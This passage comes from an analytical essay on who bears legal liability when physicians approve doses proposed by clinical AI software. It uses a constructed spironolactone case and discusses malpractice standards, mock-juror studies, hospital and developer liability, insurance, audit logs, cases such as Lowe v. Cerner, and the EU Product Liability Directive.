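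### Whether a careful physician would have looked for a newer result

The patient's expert would say that five weeks is too long for a heart failure patient on spironolactone, and that asking "have you had any blood tests lately?" takes a few seconds. The physician's expert would reply that the label sets no limit on a result's age and that patients in the RALES trial went four weeks between tests. Both positions are reasonable, and I would not expect every jury to decide the same way.

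The patient's lawyer will also look for other omissions. Pfizer's written instructions call for a potassium test within a week of changing the dose. If the physician approved 50 mg without arranging one, the patient has a simpler argument based on those instructions. The lawyer would still have to show that the test would have come in time to prevent the hospital admission.

Being busy is a poor defence. The standard of care allows for limited resources, so a rural family doctor need not do everything a heart failure clinic could. But the physician did not have to approve a dose she had no time to consider, and she could have left the rest of the batch until the afternoon.

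The claim against her looks much stronger if yesterday's 5.7 was on her screen beside the proposed 50 mg, because few experts would defend doubling the dose at that level. Automation bias would not excuse her for missing the number, though it might explain how she did.

If the physician could not have obtained the result, perhaps because the other clinic's laboratory had not yet released it, the patient would have to argue that a careful physician would have ordered a new test before doubling the dose. That is harder to prove, because Pfizer's instruction covers testing after a dose change and leaves testing beforehand to the physician's judgement.

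Now suppose the software was right. The patient's potassium had been 4.4 a week earlier, and the program proposed raising the dose from 25 mg to 50 mg, but the physician kept it at 25 mg. A month later the patient was hospitalized with worsening heart failure. The label allows an increase "as clinically indicated", so staying at 25 mg would usually be defensible, and the patient would struggle to prove that another 25 mg would have prevented the admission. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a UK-focused article, argues that refusing a machine's advice is not automatically negligent, even if the machine outperforms the average physician. The test is what a human clinician could reasonably understand and act on at the time.

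### Eight combinations of advice and decision

The best-known analysis of these variations comes from Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. Their example is an AI that recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommends either the standard dose or an unusual one, the advice is either right or wrong for her, and the physician either follows or rejects it. This gives eight outcomes under existing law:

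| The AI's advice | Physician follows it | Physician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, right for the patient | No injury, no liability | Injury, liability |
| Standard dose, wrong for the patient | Injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Unusual dose, right for the patient | No injury, no liability | Injury, no liability |
| Unusual dose, wrong for the patient | Injury, liability | No injury, no liability |

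The patient is injured in four of the eight cases. The physician is liable in two of those four, and in both she gave an unusual dose. Whether she agreed with the AI does not affect her liability, because the standard of care is what competent physicians do, and a physician who meets it is not negligent even if the patient is injured.

A physician worried about lawsuits should therefore use AI to confirm what she would have done anyway. Sara Gerke, one of the three authors, still called this the safest approach in October 2025 (Medical Economics, 2025). It is sound advice for the physician but can harm a patient who needs an unusual dose. In the third row, nobody is liable when the physician ignores a better treatment found by the AI and the patient suffers as a result.

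The spironolactone case could fall in either of two rows of the table. An increase to 50 mg is standard care with the older potassium result of 4.6, but plainly not with the newer result of 5.7. The case belongs in the second row if a careful physician would have relied on the older result, and in the fourth if she would have found the newer one. Before anyone can apply the table, a jury must decide how far the physician should have looked.

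Many titration decisions are less clear-cut than the chemotherapy example. If 25 mg and 50 mg are both acceptable, the physician meets the standard of care whether or not she follows the software. Her lawyer will then have to defend how she chose the dose more than the dose itself.

### If using the software became the standard

The standard of care changes as physicians' practice changes, and FDA clearance or guidelines from medical societies can speed that up. The standard would probably change drug by drug, so insulin software could become routine in diabetes clinics while cardiologists still chose spironolactone doses themselves.

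The bottom-left cell of the table would change first. A physician who followed the software to an unusual dose could argue that competent colleagues now do the same. HealthExec reported that Price and his colleagues expected this defence to become available well before courts held physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. That liability would come later partly because many states have a rule protecting physicians who follow a "respectable minority" of the profession. The rule would protect physicians who still chose doses by hand for some years after most of their colleagues had stopped.

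A clinic might eventually have to explain why it did not use software. Stanford HAI's *Liability Risk Healthcare AI* (2024), a policy brief based on Mello and Guha's work, notes that older decision support has helped health care organisations prevent injuries and malpractice claims, so declining to adopt new tools could eventually be seen as harmful.

Signing every proposal would still be unsafe. If the software became standard, a standard way of using it would develop too, and for spironolactone that would surely include checking the date of the potassium result. The physician in the constructed case might then have a stronger defence for using the program but a weaker one for how she used it.

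### Mock jurors and the chemotherapy dose

Juries decide malpractice cases that go to trial, and they may judge physicians differently than law professors do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with a nationally representative sample of US adults. Each participant read one version of the ovarian cancer scenario. The AI recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or 4,500 mg, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher score means a lower risk of liability.

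Of the 2,060 people who finished, the researchers excluded about a third, nearly all for failing comprehension checks, though including them did not change the findings. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and analysed the answers of 1,202 US adults. The average ratings were:

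| Advice and decision | 2020 experiment | 2023 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI advised the standard dose, physician accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| AI advised the unusual dose, physician accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| AI advised the unusual dose, physician rejected it | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| AI advised the standard dose, physician rejected it | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Participants gave physicians credit for standard care and separately for following the AI. In the second row, a physician who harmed a patient by following a computer's advice to give five times the usual dose of a toxic drug scored no worse than one who rejected the advice and gave the usual dose. This is surprising because, under the 2019 analysis, only the physician who gave the higher dose should be liable.

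Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as a replication. The pattern held, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. This may be because public opinion of medical AI changed or because the question was worded slightly differently. In the later experiment, even the least popular decision scored above the scale's midpoint of 4.

One limitation of the experiment is that the patient was always harmed, so the AI's advice was always wrong when the physician accepted it and right when she rejected it. Knowing the outcome may have led participants to judge physicians more harshly for rejecting advice that proved correct. Real juries also know the outcome, so the same bias would arise in court.

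Tacconelli and colleagues also asked German physicians, because German judges rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts. The 248 physicians in the analysis rated accepting standard advice at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31. They were more lenient than the US public overall and judged accepting the unusual dose about as reasonable as accepting the standard one. All of them came from four academic hospitals, and few court experts are likely to resemble them, so their ratings are only a hint of how a German case might go.

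### Radiologists who disagreed with AI

Other experiments have used scans, where the AI's finding can be clearly correct. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it.

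When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, thinks that without this information people tend to imagine that AI "gets everything perfect".

The way the radiologist used the AI also affected whether participants sided with the patient. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a second experiment with 282 participants, which later appeared in *Nature Health*. In both scenarios, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist disagreed, and the patient was left with irreversible brain damage after receiving a blood thinner. When the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result in view, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared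 with 52.9% when the radiologist first read it alone and then again with the AI.

A physician who wrongly refuses a dose increase resembles these radiologists, and a jury might well hold the refusal against her. Her defence would be stronger than theirs, because a bleed is either on the scan or not, while two careful physicians can disagree about a dose. The spironolactone physician made the opposite mistake by agreeing with software that was wrong. Her case is closest to that of the radiologist who missed the bleed along with the AI, whom jurors treated about as they would have if no AI had been used. On this evidence, her agreement with the software would neither help her defence much nor hurt it.

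All these experiments leave out much of a real trial. Participants heard no opposing experts and didn't discuss the case with other jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues told their participants to assume that the physician's decision had caused the harm, but the spironolactone claim might fail on that very point. Most malpractice cases settle, and a judge can dismiss one before trial if the physician clearly gave standard care. The ratings are more useful to lawyers for estimating what a case is worth than for predicting a verdict.

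### The hospital's liability

An employer is responsible for its employees' negligence at work, so a patient harmed by the negligence of a physician on the hospital's payroll can claim against the hospital without proving that its managers did anything wrong. Many US hospital physicians are independent contractors, but the patient may still succeed against the hospital by showing that it presented the physician as its own, for instance by putting its name on the physician's badge and on the patient's letters.

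Both routes fail if the physician was not negligent, which is quite possible here. The patient then has to show that the hospital itself was negligent. Courts already expect hospitals to check a physician's competence before she starts practising there and every couple of years afterwards. A lawyer could argue for a similar duty to vet dosing software, although no reported decision seems to have settled the point.

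The closest precedent may be *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a New Mexico case about a defective jaw implant. The appeals court refused to hold the hospital liable simply because the implant was defective, but left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implant's safety. The judges worried that such a duty might cost a lot and merely duplicate the FDA's work. Testing dosing software that is exempt from device regulation would not duplicate that work, because the FDA has never examined the software. If the hospital doesn't test the program before installing it, perhaps nobody outside the company will.

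A hospital's responsibility continues after it selects the program. If the hospital could have limited the age of the potassium results the program accepted, or displayed their dates, doing so might have taken an afternoon. A hospital that tested the program for a month on old records with known outcomes would have had a good chance of discovering that the program raised doses based on outdated results.

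Staffing could be the most damaging subject at trial if managers gave the physician only 15 seconds for each proposal. Courts have been reluctant to make hospitals supervise every treatment decision as a physician makes it, but managers set the length of the queue in advance, and it affects every patient in it. The patient's lawyer could reasonably argue that no physician would have caught the problem under those conditions. Because that argument would shift blame from the physician to the hospital, the two may need separate lawyers.

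The hospital also has to monitor the software after installation. If a pharmacist had reported two similar increases in the spring and the hospital had done nothing, the third patient's claim would be much stronger than the first's, because the hospital would have known about the earlier increases.

Hospitals and software companies often negotiate indemnities in their contracts, which are promises by one side to cover the other's losses. Medical Economics (2025) notes that these can shift liability long before a case reaches court. The patient is not a party to the contract and can still sue the hospital. A hospital that has agreed to indemnify the developer could end up paying for the developer's programming error as well as its own mistakes.

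### Medical boards

A state medical board can discipline a physician even if no patient was hurt. In April 2024, the boards' national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted a policy on AI, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, with Gerke among its expert advisers. Under the policy, the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm. A physician who follows the AI's advice must be ready to explain why, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be".

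On that view, a physician who signs forty doses in two minutes has acted unprofessionally even if all forty are right. This standard is stricter than malpractice law, which requires an injury, and I think it's the better rule for a licensing board, whose job is to stop dangerous habits before they hurt someone. The policy isn't binding on state boards, but a patient's expert could quote it to a jury.

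Its treatment of refusals is less convincing. Under its approach, a physician who departs from the AI's advice should write down her reasons, and the reason should generally be that following the advice would breach the standard of care. For spironolactone, 25 mg and 50 mg may both meet that standard. A physician may then have a good reason to prefer the lower dose, such as that the patient lives alone and rarely gets to the laboratory, but it wouldn't quite meet this requirement.

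FSMB assigns some of the responsibility to hospitals. It recommends that they train physicians to use AI tools, give physicians reports on each tool's performance and regularly review whether the tools work. A plaintiff could cite these recommendations in court against a hospital that had followed none of them.

The policy assumes that a physician is there to take responsibility. FSMB (2026) has since announced a workgroup to draft guidance for boards, with particular attention to AI that works with little or no direct physician supervision. In July, 11 organisations used Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) to ask the federation to go further and press boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until there had been more review of their legality and safety.

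### Physicians' insurance

Most US physicians have malpractice insurance, which they or their employer buy, and which pays for lawyers and for any settlement or award up to a limit. Policies generally cover negligence in the physician's professional services, and reviewing a proposed dose should count as one of those services. Coverage is less certain for a physician whose name appears on prescriptions she never reviewed, as can happen in Utah. She should find out in writing whether her policy covers this before she agrees to the arrangement.

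Many policies are "claims-made", meaning that the policy in force when the patient claims is the one that pays. A physician might sign a dose in 2026 under a policy that doesn't mention AI and receive the claim in 2028 under one that excludes AI. Before renewing, she needs to check for new exclusions that could apply to doses she has already signed. If she changes insurers or retires, she may also need to buy "tail" cover for later claims.

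A common malpractice policy pays up to $1 million for one claim and $3 million in a year. A physician's own mistakes usually harm one patient at a time, but a fault in dosing software can affect many patients in the same week. If five of them each won $1 million, the policy would cover only three of the awards.

Insurance doesn't cover everything a physician stands to lose. Policies often pay little or nothing towards defending a licence. If an insurer pays a malpractice settlement on her behalf, it must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that hospitals check when they hire. She therefore has reason to care whether the settlement is in her name or only the hospital's, even if she pays nothing either way.

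### What audit logs could prove

Hospital record systems log who opened which part of a patient's record and when. Federal security rules require hospitals to record this activity, and a patient's lawyer can usually obtain the relevant part of the log once a lawsuit begins. If the log shows that a physician opened a batch of doses at 12:40 and signed the fortieth at 12:42, she will find it hard to convince a jury that she considered each patient carefully.

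The timing helps prove breach but may not help prove causation. If the potassium of 5.7 was under a results tab that she never opened, the log is evidence of both, because one click would have shown her the danger. If the result existed only at another clinic, she could have spent three minutes on the chart and still not seen it. The patient's lawyer would then have to persuade the jury that a physician who took her time would also have telephoned the other clinic.

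Short review times in the log can mislead. Some physicians read all the charts in the morning and sign the orders together after lunch, so a fair reading of the log has to cover the whole day. The log also doesn't record what a physician already knew about a patient she had treated for ten years.

The log could help a careful physician by showing that she opened the laboratory results, looked at the date, and entered her own dose before the software displayed its proposal. The second radiology experiment suggests that jurors would give her credit for this even if she turned out to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* repeats a recommendation that clinicians record a reason for accepting or rejecting advice other than the fact that the system produced it. A short note such as "K 4.6 on 2 September, still breathless, repeat K in one week" would also help her, and it takes ten seconds to type.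 An automatic "reviewed and agreed" in all forty charts would do her more harm than good if the log showed that each review lasted three seconds.

The same records can be used against the hospital. If its physicians spent an average of three seconds on each proposal for a year, managers either knew or could have found out with a simple query. Not reviewing the logs would be a mistake for patients, and probably for the hospital too, because the raw logs exist whether or not anyone has read them. Some hospitals may still be tempted to avoid reviewing them, since state laws that keep quality reviews out of court vary and often don't cover ordinary logs.

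A record of clicks and times is of limited use unless it also shows what was on the screen. By the time of a trial, the developer may have updated the program several times, and nobody will remember whether the old version displayed the date of the potassium result. In the spironolactone case, that detail could decide whether the jury blames the physician for ignoring the date or the hospital for installing a program that did not show it. The log should store the software version, the data it used and an image of the proposal as the physician saw it.

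## Claims against the software developer

A saved image of the proposal would also be evidence about the software's developer. The spironolactone patient could sue the developer together with the physician and the hospital, or after settling with them. Such a claim usually relies on product liability, a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product. The patient might first have to persuade the court that software is a product, and would then have to show that the program was defective even though it worked as the developer intended.

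### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own design, as when a bottle labelled 25 mg contains 50 mg tablets. These defects are rare in software because copies are normally identical. One could arise if the developer designed the program to reject potassium results more than a week old, but a damaged installation at one clinic skipped the check. Nothing like that happened in the constructed case.

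A design defect is a danger in the plan itself. Most states require the patient to show that a reasonable, safer design existed and that the injury was foreseeable, according to Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*. Here, a safer program would not propose a dose increase without a potassium result from the past week. The developer would reply that the label sets no such limit and that extra tests delay treatment. That is a fair point, but a potassium test is cheap and most increases can wait a few days for one.

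If the patient's lawyer argues only that the screen should have shown the date of the result, the developer can answer that a physician with 15 seconds per patient would have signed anyway. A stronger alternative design is a program that requires a new test, because it would have worked even with a hurried physician. The test would probably have shown a potassium near 5.7, and the program would then not have proposed 50 mg.

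A product has a warning defect if its maker fails to give instructions or warnings that would have made it reasonably safe. The spironolactone program had no access to results from the other clinic, and its developer surely knew that such gaps were possible. The words "outside results not included" beside the proposed dose would be a much stronger warning than a sentence on page 60 of the manual. Even a good warning may not defeat the design claim, since a developer that could easily have built in a check may not be allowed to leave that check to the physician.

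### Whether software is a product

If dosing software counts as a product, many states hold its maker strictly liable for a defect, so the patient need not prove negligence. If it counts as a service or a source of information, the patient generally must prove negligence. The difference is smaller for design and warning claims, because many courts judge those by whether the maker's choices were reasonable, even under strict liability.

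Courts have hesitated to call standalone software a product, especially when it gives information or advice, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' article *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*. Product liability law developed around physical objects, and judges are wary of making authors and publishers strictly liable for ideas. In one non-medical case that Mello and Guha describe, the court dismissed design claims, reasoning that algorithms were not products and that liability might infringe free speech.

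A program that displays a titration table resembles a textbook, but software that reads a patient's results and fills in a dose for a physician to sign is harder to defend as speech, because the physician uses it to produce an order.

A federal court in Florida took a broader view in May 2025. It held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot can be a product for design claims, according to *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026). The ruling came early in the case, and the parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review it.

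### *Lowe v. Cerner*: thirty orders signed together

*Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), decided by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, concerned hospital ordering software. In April 2016 a surgeon in Virginia removed the gallbladder of Michael Taylor, a 25-year-old with sleep apnea. At 4:34 that afternoon she signed a batch of orders that included continuous monitoring of his blood oxygen, to begin immediately. She chose "daily" and "once" from the menus. The hospital had configured "once" to trigger a 10 a.m. start, based on its pharmacy's schedule, but the entry screen still displayed 4:34 p.m. Cerner had built in that display, and the hospital could not change it.

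The 10 a.m. start did appear on a second screen, which listed the surgeon's unsigned orders. The oxygen order was the last of 30, and she would have had to scroll through several screens to read them all. The software let her sign the whole list without scrolling through it, and she did. Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen continuously overnight. At about 10:30 the next morning she found him unresponsive, and he was left with brain damage.

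His grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and the surgeon's employer and sued Cerner for $50 million. The trial judge ruled for Cerner without a trial. In November 2022 the appeals court reversed that ruling 2–1, holding that a jury could find two design defects: the misleading start time and the feature that let a physician approve orders she had not viewed. Lowe's experts had relied on published usability standards for health records. The software's government certification for "safety-enhanced design" did not bar her claim, because Virginia law also lets a plaintiff prove a defect through industry standards or reasonable consumer expectations.

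Cerner blamed the surgeon, the nurses and the hospital's settings. The majority answered that an injury can have several legal causes and that Lowe did not have to rule out the others. To escape liability on this ground, Cerner would have to prove that someone else's negligence had entirely displaced its own as a cause. Under that rule, the spironolactone physician's signature would not by itself clear the developer.

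The warning claim survived because of a 2009 complaint from a physician at another hospital, who reported that Cerner's software had delayed a patient's drug until the next day. Cerner responded by showing the start time in a brighter colour on that hospital's system. A dosing company that adds test dates after one clinic raises a concern would be wise to tell its other customers why.

In his dissent, Judge Wilkinson called the case simple negligence by the people caring for Taylor. Staff had also failed to act on the anesthesiologist's handwritten order for the same monitoring, and they had used Cerner's software for six years without mishap. He feared that such lawsuits would discourage products that make care safer. The six years are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody might ever have noticed monitoring that started late but caused no harm. But he had a point about causation,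 because if the nurses ignored one order, a correct electronic order might not have saved Taylor either.

Wilkinson also noted that Lowe's settlement with the hospital fell within Virginia's limits on malpractice awards. Where a state caps awards against physicians and hospitals, a badly injured patient has a strong reason to sue the software company as well.

The decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts. It sent both claims to trial without finding that the software was defective. Boranian (2022), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, read the court as treating software as a product. Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023) called the wider debate "far from settled". Lowe's claim was for negligence, so the ruling offers little guidance on strict liability.

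The spironolactone patient has a weaker complaint about the screen than Lowe did, because Cerner's screen showed the wrong start time, while the potassium result of 4.6 was accurate but old. The complaint about signing in batches is much closer to Lowe's. If the program let the physician approve forty doses without opening any of them, an expert could criticise it in nearly the same words.

### *Skounakis v. Sotillo*: software that recommended the drugs

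In *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018), a New Jersey Appellate Division case, the problem was the software's recommendation itself. Michelle Skounakis had been in weight-loss treatment for almost six months when her progress stalled. Her physician, an obstetrician-gynaecologist following a program designed by a company called Dr. G's, prescribed Cytomel, a thyroid hormone. Skounakis had already been given phendimetrazine, a weight-loss drug that can raise the heart rate. Cytomel's US label carries a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, about its use for weight loss. Skounakis died of a blocked coronary artery within 15 days.

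Her husband sued the physician and Dr. G's. His expert, a cardiologist, said the combination had caused her death and that the program should not have included it. The trial court excluded the cardiologist's opinion on the program, partly because he was not a software expert, and the case failed. The appeals court reversed and ordered a trial. The cardiologist did not need to explain the code, because he was criticising the choice of drugs.

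That reasoning would help the spironolactone patient, whose expert could say, without knowing how the program was written, that nobody should double the dose on a five-week-old potassium result. But Mello and Guha studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software and found that plaintiffs who could show only that a program had made an error tended to lose, because courts wanted to know how and why the error had happened.

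The difficulty a patient faces in bringing a claim may depend on how the software sets doses. A missing time limit in a table of rules is easy to identify. But if a learned policy gives a patient too much insulin, the cause might be the training records, the score that weighed low blood sugar against high, or a faulty glucose reading. The patient's expert would need the developer's files to determine which.

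*Skounakis* is also unpublished and left much undecided. Weiss (2018), in *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?*, asks whether a program can have its own standard of care, and how a patient proves that software caused an injury when only the physician could prescribe. He presumes that courts would still hold the physician to her own duty of judgement. The patient could still have a claim against the developer, since both could have been negligent.

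### How the physician's signature can shield the developer

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or device meets its duty to warn by warning the prescribing clinician, not the patient. Pfizer, for example, can put the danger of high potassium on spironolactone's label and expect physicians to apply the warning. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* traces the doctrine to the assumptions that a physician can translate general warnings into advice for one patient and that makers had no practical way to warn patients directly.

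A dosing company that told the physician its program missed outside test results could seek the same protection, arguing that it owed the patient no separate warning. The argument is good if the warning was clear and the physician could act on it, for example by asking the patient about recent tests. It is much weaker when a language model omits something from its summary, because the developer is better placed than the physician to discover that fault.

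Weiss also raises the possibility that Dr. G's told physicians to read the labels of the drugs its program recommended, and the labels warned of the danger. A court could then decide that the company had done enough. I doubt it should, at least if the company knew that its program recommended a dangerous combination. The company could have removed the recommendation, and a general instruction to read labels would not alert a physician to the conflict between this recommendation and the label.

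The learned intermediary doctrine in its classic form covers failures to warn but does not excuse a defective design. Courts also do not extend it to everyone involved in a prescription. In 2023, for example, the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed rulings that had used it to protect pharmacies accused of negligently filling a patient's prescriptions for addictive drugs.

The signature can also help the developer prove that its mistake made no difference. If the physician testifies that she always raises spironolactone at a potassium of 4.6 and never reads on-screen notices, a better warning would not have saved the patient.

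A licence can reinforce that defence. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023), a young man with a family history of congenital heart defects died weeks after screening software classified his heart as normal. The court dismissed his family's ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licence, which the patient had not negotiated, gave physicians the final decision. The claim against the physicians went forward. Mello and Guha conclude from such cases that a developer's liability will vary by contract and by state.

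### Software behind the clinician and software that advises patients

Etkin and Joralemon argue that the learned intermediary doctrine applies differently depending on who receives the software's advice. In their first pathway, software advises a clinician, who decides what reaches the patient. The developer may then be protected from failure-to-warn claims, although they acknowledge scholars' doubts that a physician can act as an intermediary for a system whose reasoning she cannot see. In the second, a chatbot advises the patient without a clinician involved, so the reason for protecting the developer no longer applies and the developer owes its duty directly to the patient. Courts have not settled whether that duty comes from strict product liability, negligence or something else.

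The spironolactone program belongs in the first pathway. MODI is harder to place, because a clinician prescribes the app but does not approve each dose. DreaMed could say that the prescriber is a learned intermediary for the app's general risks, such as what happens if a patient forgets to record an injection. She can't be one for a particular dose on a Tuesday night that she never sees. Courts may therefore have to apply the doctrine to some warnings about a product and not to others. (Etkin and Joralemon leave Utah's automated renewals out of their analysis as a separate, third pathway.)

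Etkin and Joralemon are more urgently concerned about the physician. In a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults, 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medications because of what it told them. Etkin and Joralemon think courts may come to expect clinicians to ask patients about such use, as they already ask about supplements and over-the-counter drugs. They propose adding one intake question about chatbot advice on medicines or symptoms.

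Asking patients about chatbot advice is easy and could matter for dosing. If a heart failure patient has stopped spironolactone on a chatbot's advice, software that assumes she still takes 25 mg would propose 50 mg because the lower dose seems not to be working. But the legal duty to ask is a prediction, and Etkin and Joralemon cite no case in which a physician lost for failing to ask. Another compulsory question would also take time from questions about blood tests.

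### Whether FDA review blocks a lawsuit

Federal law sometimes overrides state-law claims (preemption). In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state claims that challenge the safety of a device with premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding route. Otherwise, a jury could in effect require a different design from the one the FDA approved in detail. A patient can still sue if the maker broke FDA requirements and state law provides a matching claim.

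The 510(k) route gives developers much less protection. The Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance did not preempt the design claims in that case, because the FDA had compared the device with an older one and had not required a particular design. MODI, EndoTool and Updoc's insulin app have only this weaker protection. Mello and Guha's brief describes preemption for certain "cleared" devices, but the strong protection applies to approved ones. The developer of an exempt spironolactone program would have even less protection.

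510(k) clearance may not help a developer in front of a jury. In a case over a medical device made by C. R. Bard, the Fourth Circuit upheld the exclusion of evidence of 510(k) clearance because it would prejudice jurors more than inform them about the design, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Cisson v. C. R. Bard* page. The Chamber, a business lobby, had urged the court to rule the other way. New Jersey exempts makers of FDA-approved products from punitive damages, but Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that devices with only 510(k) clearance do not qualify.

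Developers therefore get a substantial legal benefit from the most expensive review and little from the route most dosing software takes. That seems reasonable to me, since showing that a product resembles an older one is a poor substitute for having a court examine its design.

### Contracts between the developer and the hospital

In *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, Silvertooth (2026) calls terms of service "the most honest risk disclosures in digital health". This is a physician's opinion piece, but the point is sound because a company's lawyers have to decide in advance which losses it will refuse to pay.

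A developer might state in a disclaimer that the software only supports decisions and that the clinician is responsible for every dose. *Sampson* suggests that such a disclaimer can protect the developer. Hogan Lovells advises companies to repeat the message in marketing and training. A patient's lawyer would contrast that message with any advertisement that promised physicians a quick sign-off.

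Mello and Guha suggest an indemnity under which the developer pays for errors in the software's output and the hospital pays for poor installation or misuse. These can be hard to tell apart, as the spironolactone case shows. The program proposed the wrong dose because it used an old test result, which seems like the developer's error. But if the hospital had declined to connect the program to outside laboratories, the developer would call that poor installation. A contract could prevent some of these disputes by stating who must set the maximum age of a test result.

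A damage cap can make a generous indemnity almost worthless. Suppose a hospital pays $80,000 a year for the software, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If a patient wins $900,000 from the hospital over a software fault, the hospital can recover $80,000 and must cover the other $820,000 itself or through its insurer. A small developer might not have even $80,000, so Mello and Guha also recommend that the contract require the developer to carry a minimum amount of insurance. They think hospitals can get better terms because so many AI companies want their business. This is probably true of a large hospital system but less so of a rural clinic.

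A liability cap in the hospital's contract with the developer limits what the hospital can recover, but a patient who never agreed to it can still sue the developer for the full loss. An arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator, also generally binds only the parties to the contract. Patients who sign up for an app themselves are in a worse position because they may have accepted similar terms.

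### Doctronic's insurance and terms

Patients must accept Doctronic's terms before they can renew a prescription. *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (Jaiswal and colleagues, *JAMA Internal Medicine*, August 2026) examines this arrangement. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the findings, the terms deny that the service creates a physician-patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. Stanford FSI reports Mello's concern that the terms also disclaim liability for harm the company's products cause.

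Each term affects a different part of a claim. Without a physician-patient relationship, a patient may struggle to show that anyone owed her a duty of care. The cap limits what she could win, which may be too little to interest a lawyer. Individual arbitration stops patients from joining together, although one software fault could harm dozens of them in the same way. The state's agreement also frees Doctronic from the usual duty to keep each patient's medical record and provide it on request, so a patient may lack the best evidence of her exchange with the AI.

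Doctronic does carry malpractice insurance, and its agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies. Saag, in the physician's newsletter *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*, says the policy holds the AI to the same standard as a physician and describes Doctronic as in effect the "prescriber of record". That would be a real improvement on a developer leaving all responsibility to the clinician. But liability insurance normally pays only when the company is legally liable or agrees to settle, and Doctronic's terms try to prevent or limit that liability.

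Utah has not taken away anyone's right to sue, but Jaiswal and colleagues warn that the terms may make the right hard to use. Courts might refuse to enforce some of these terms, since many states reject advance waivers of negligence in medical care. In *Garcia*, the product claim survived the company's disclaimers. But a patient with a $5,000 hospital bill is unlikely to pay for a lawsuit to test whether the terms are enforceable.

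Jaiswal and colleagues contrast automated renewal with ordinary renewal, in which the patient can look to a named clinician, a licensing board and a malpractice insurer. In automated renewal, responsibility is spread across the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. Utah could have shortened that list by requiring Doctronic to drop the cap and the arbitration clause in return for its waiver.

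### The EU's new directive and a US bill

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computer or in the cloud. Developers are strictly liable for defects that injure people, and they can't use a contract to exclude or limit that liability to the injured person. A liability cap like Doctronic's would therefore be unenforceable against an EU patient with a claim under the directive.

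The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. These rules would help most with a learned dosing policy. They would help the spironolactone patient less, because that patient already knows what was wrong with the program and would still have to address the potassium of 5.7 on the old dose.

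A physician's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes the patient under the directive. National law may allow the developer to recover a share from the physician or hospital afterwards. The directive protects patients better than *Sampson* does, because they can collect the full amount from one defendant and leave the defendants to divide the liability among themselves.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put them into national law. Software sold before then generally stays under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. *Beyond Automation* cautions that the rules' practical effect depends on national implementation, and courts with little experience of ordering companies to disclose documents may do so sparingly. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would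 have made negligence claims over AI easier, so claims against physicians and hospitals remain largely a matter of national law.

The United States has no equivalent statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A patient would still have to prove the defect and the injury it caused, but would no longer have to argue that the software was a product.

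## Who should answer for a signed dose

The spironolactone patient can sue the physician, the hospital and the developer, but a verdict would only determine who has to pay under present law, not who should. People who argue about who should pay often use "responsible" in different senses.

### Cause, blame, explanation and payment

A person or organisation can cause a harm, deserve blame for it, owe the victim an explanation, or have to pay. A driver who runs a red light and injures a cyclist causes the harm, deserves the blame and has to explain herself, but her insurer usually pays.

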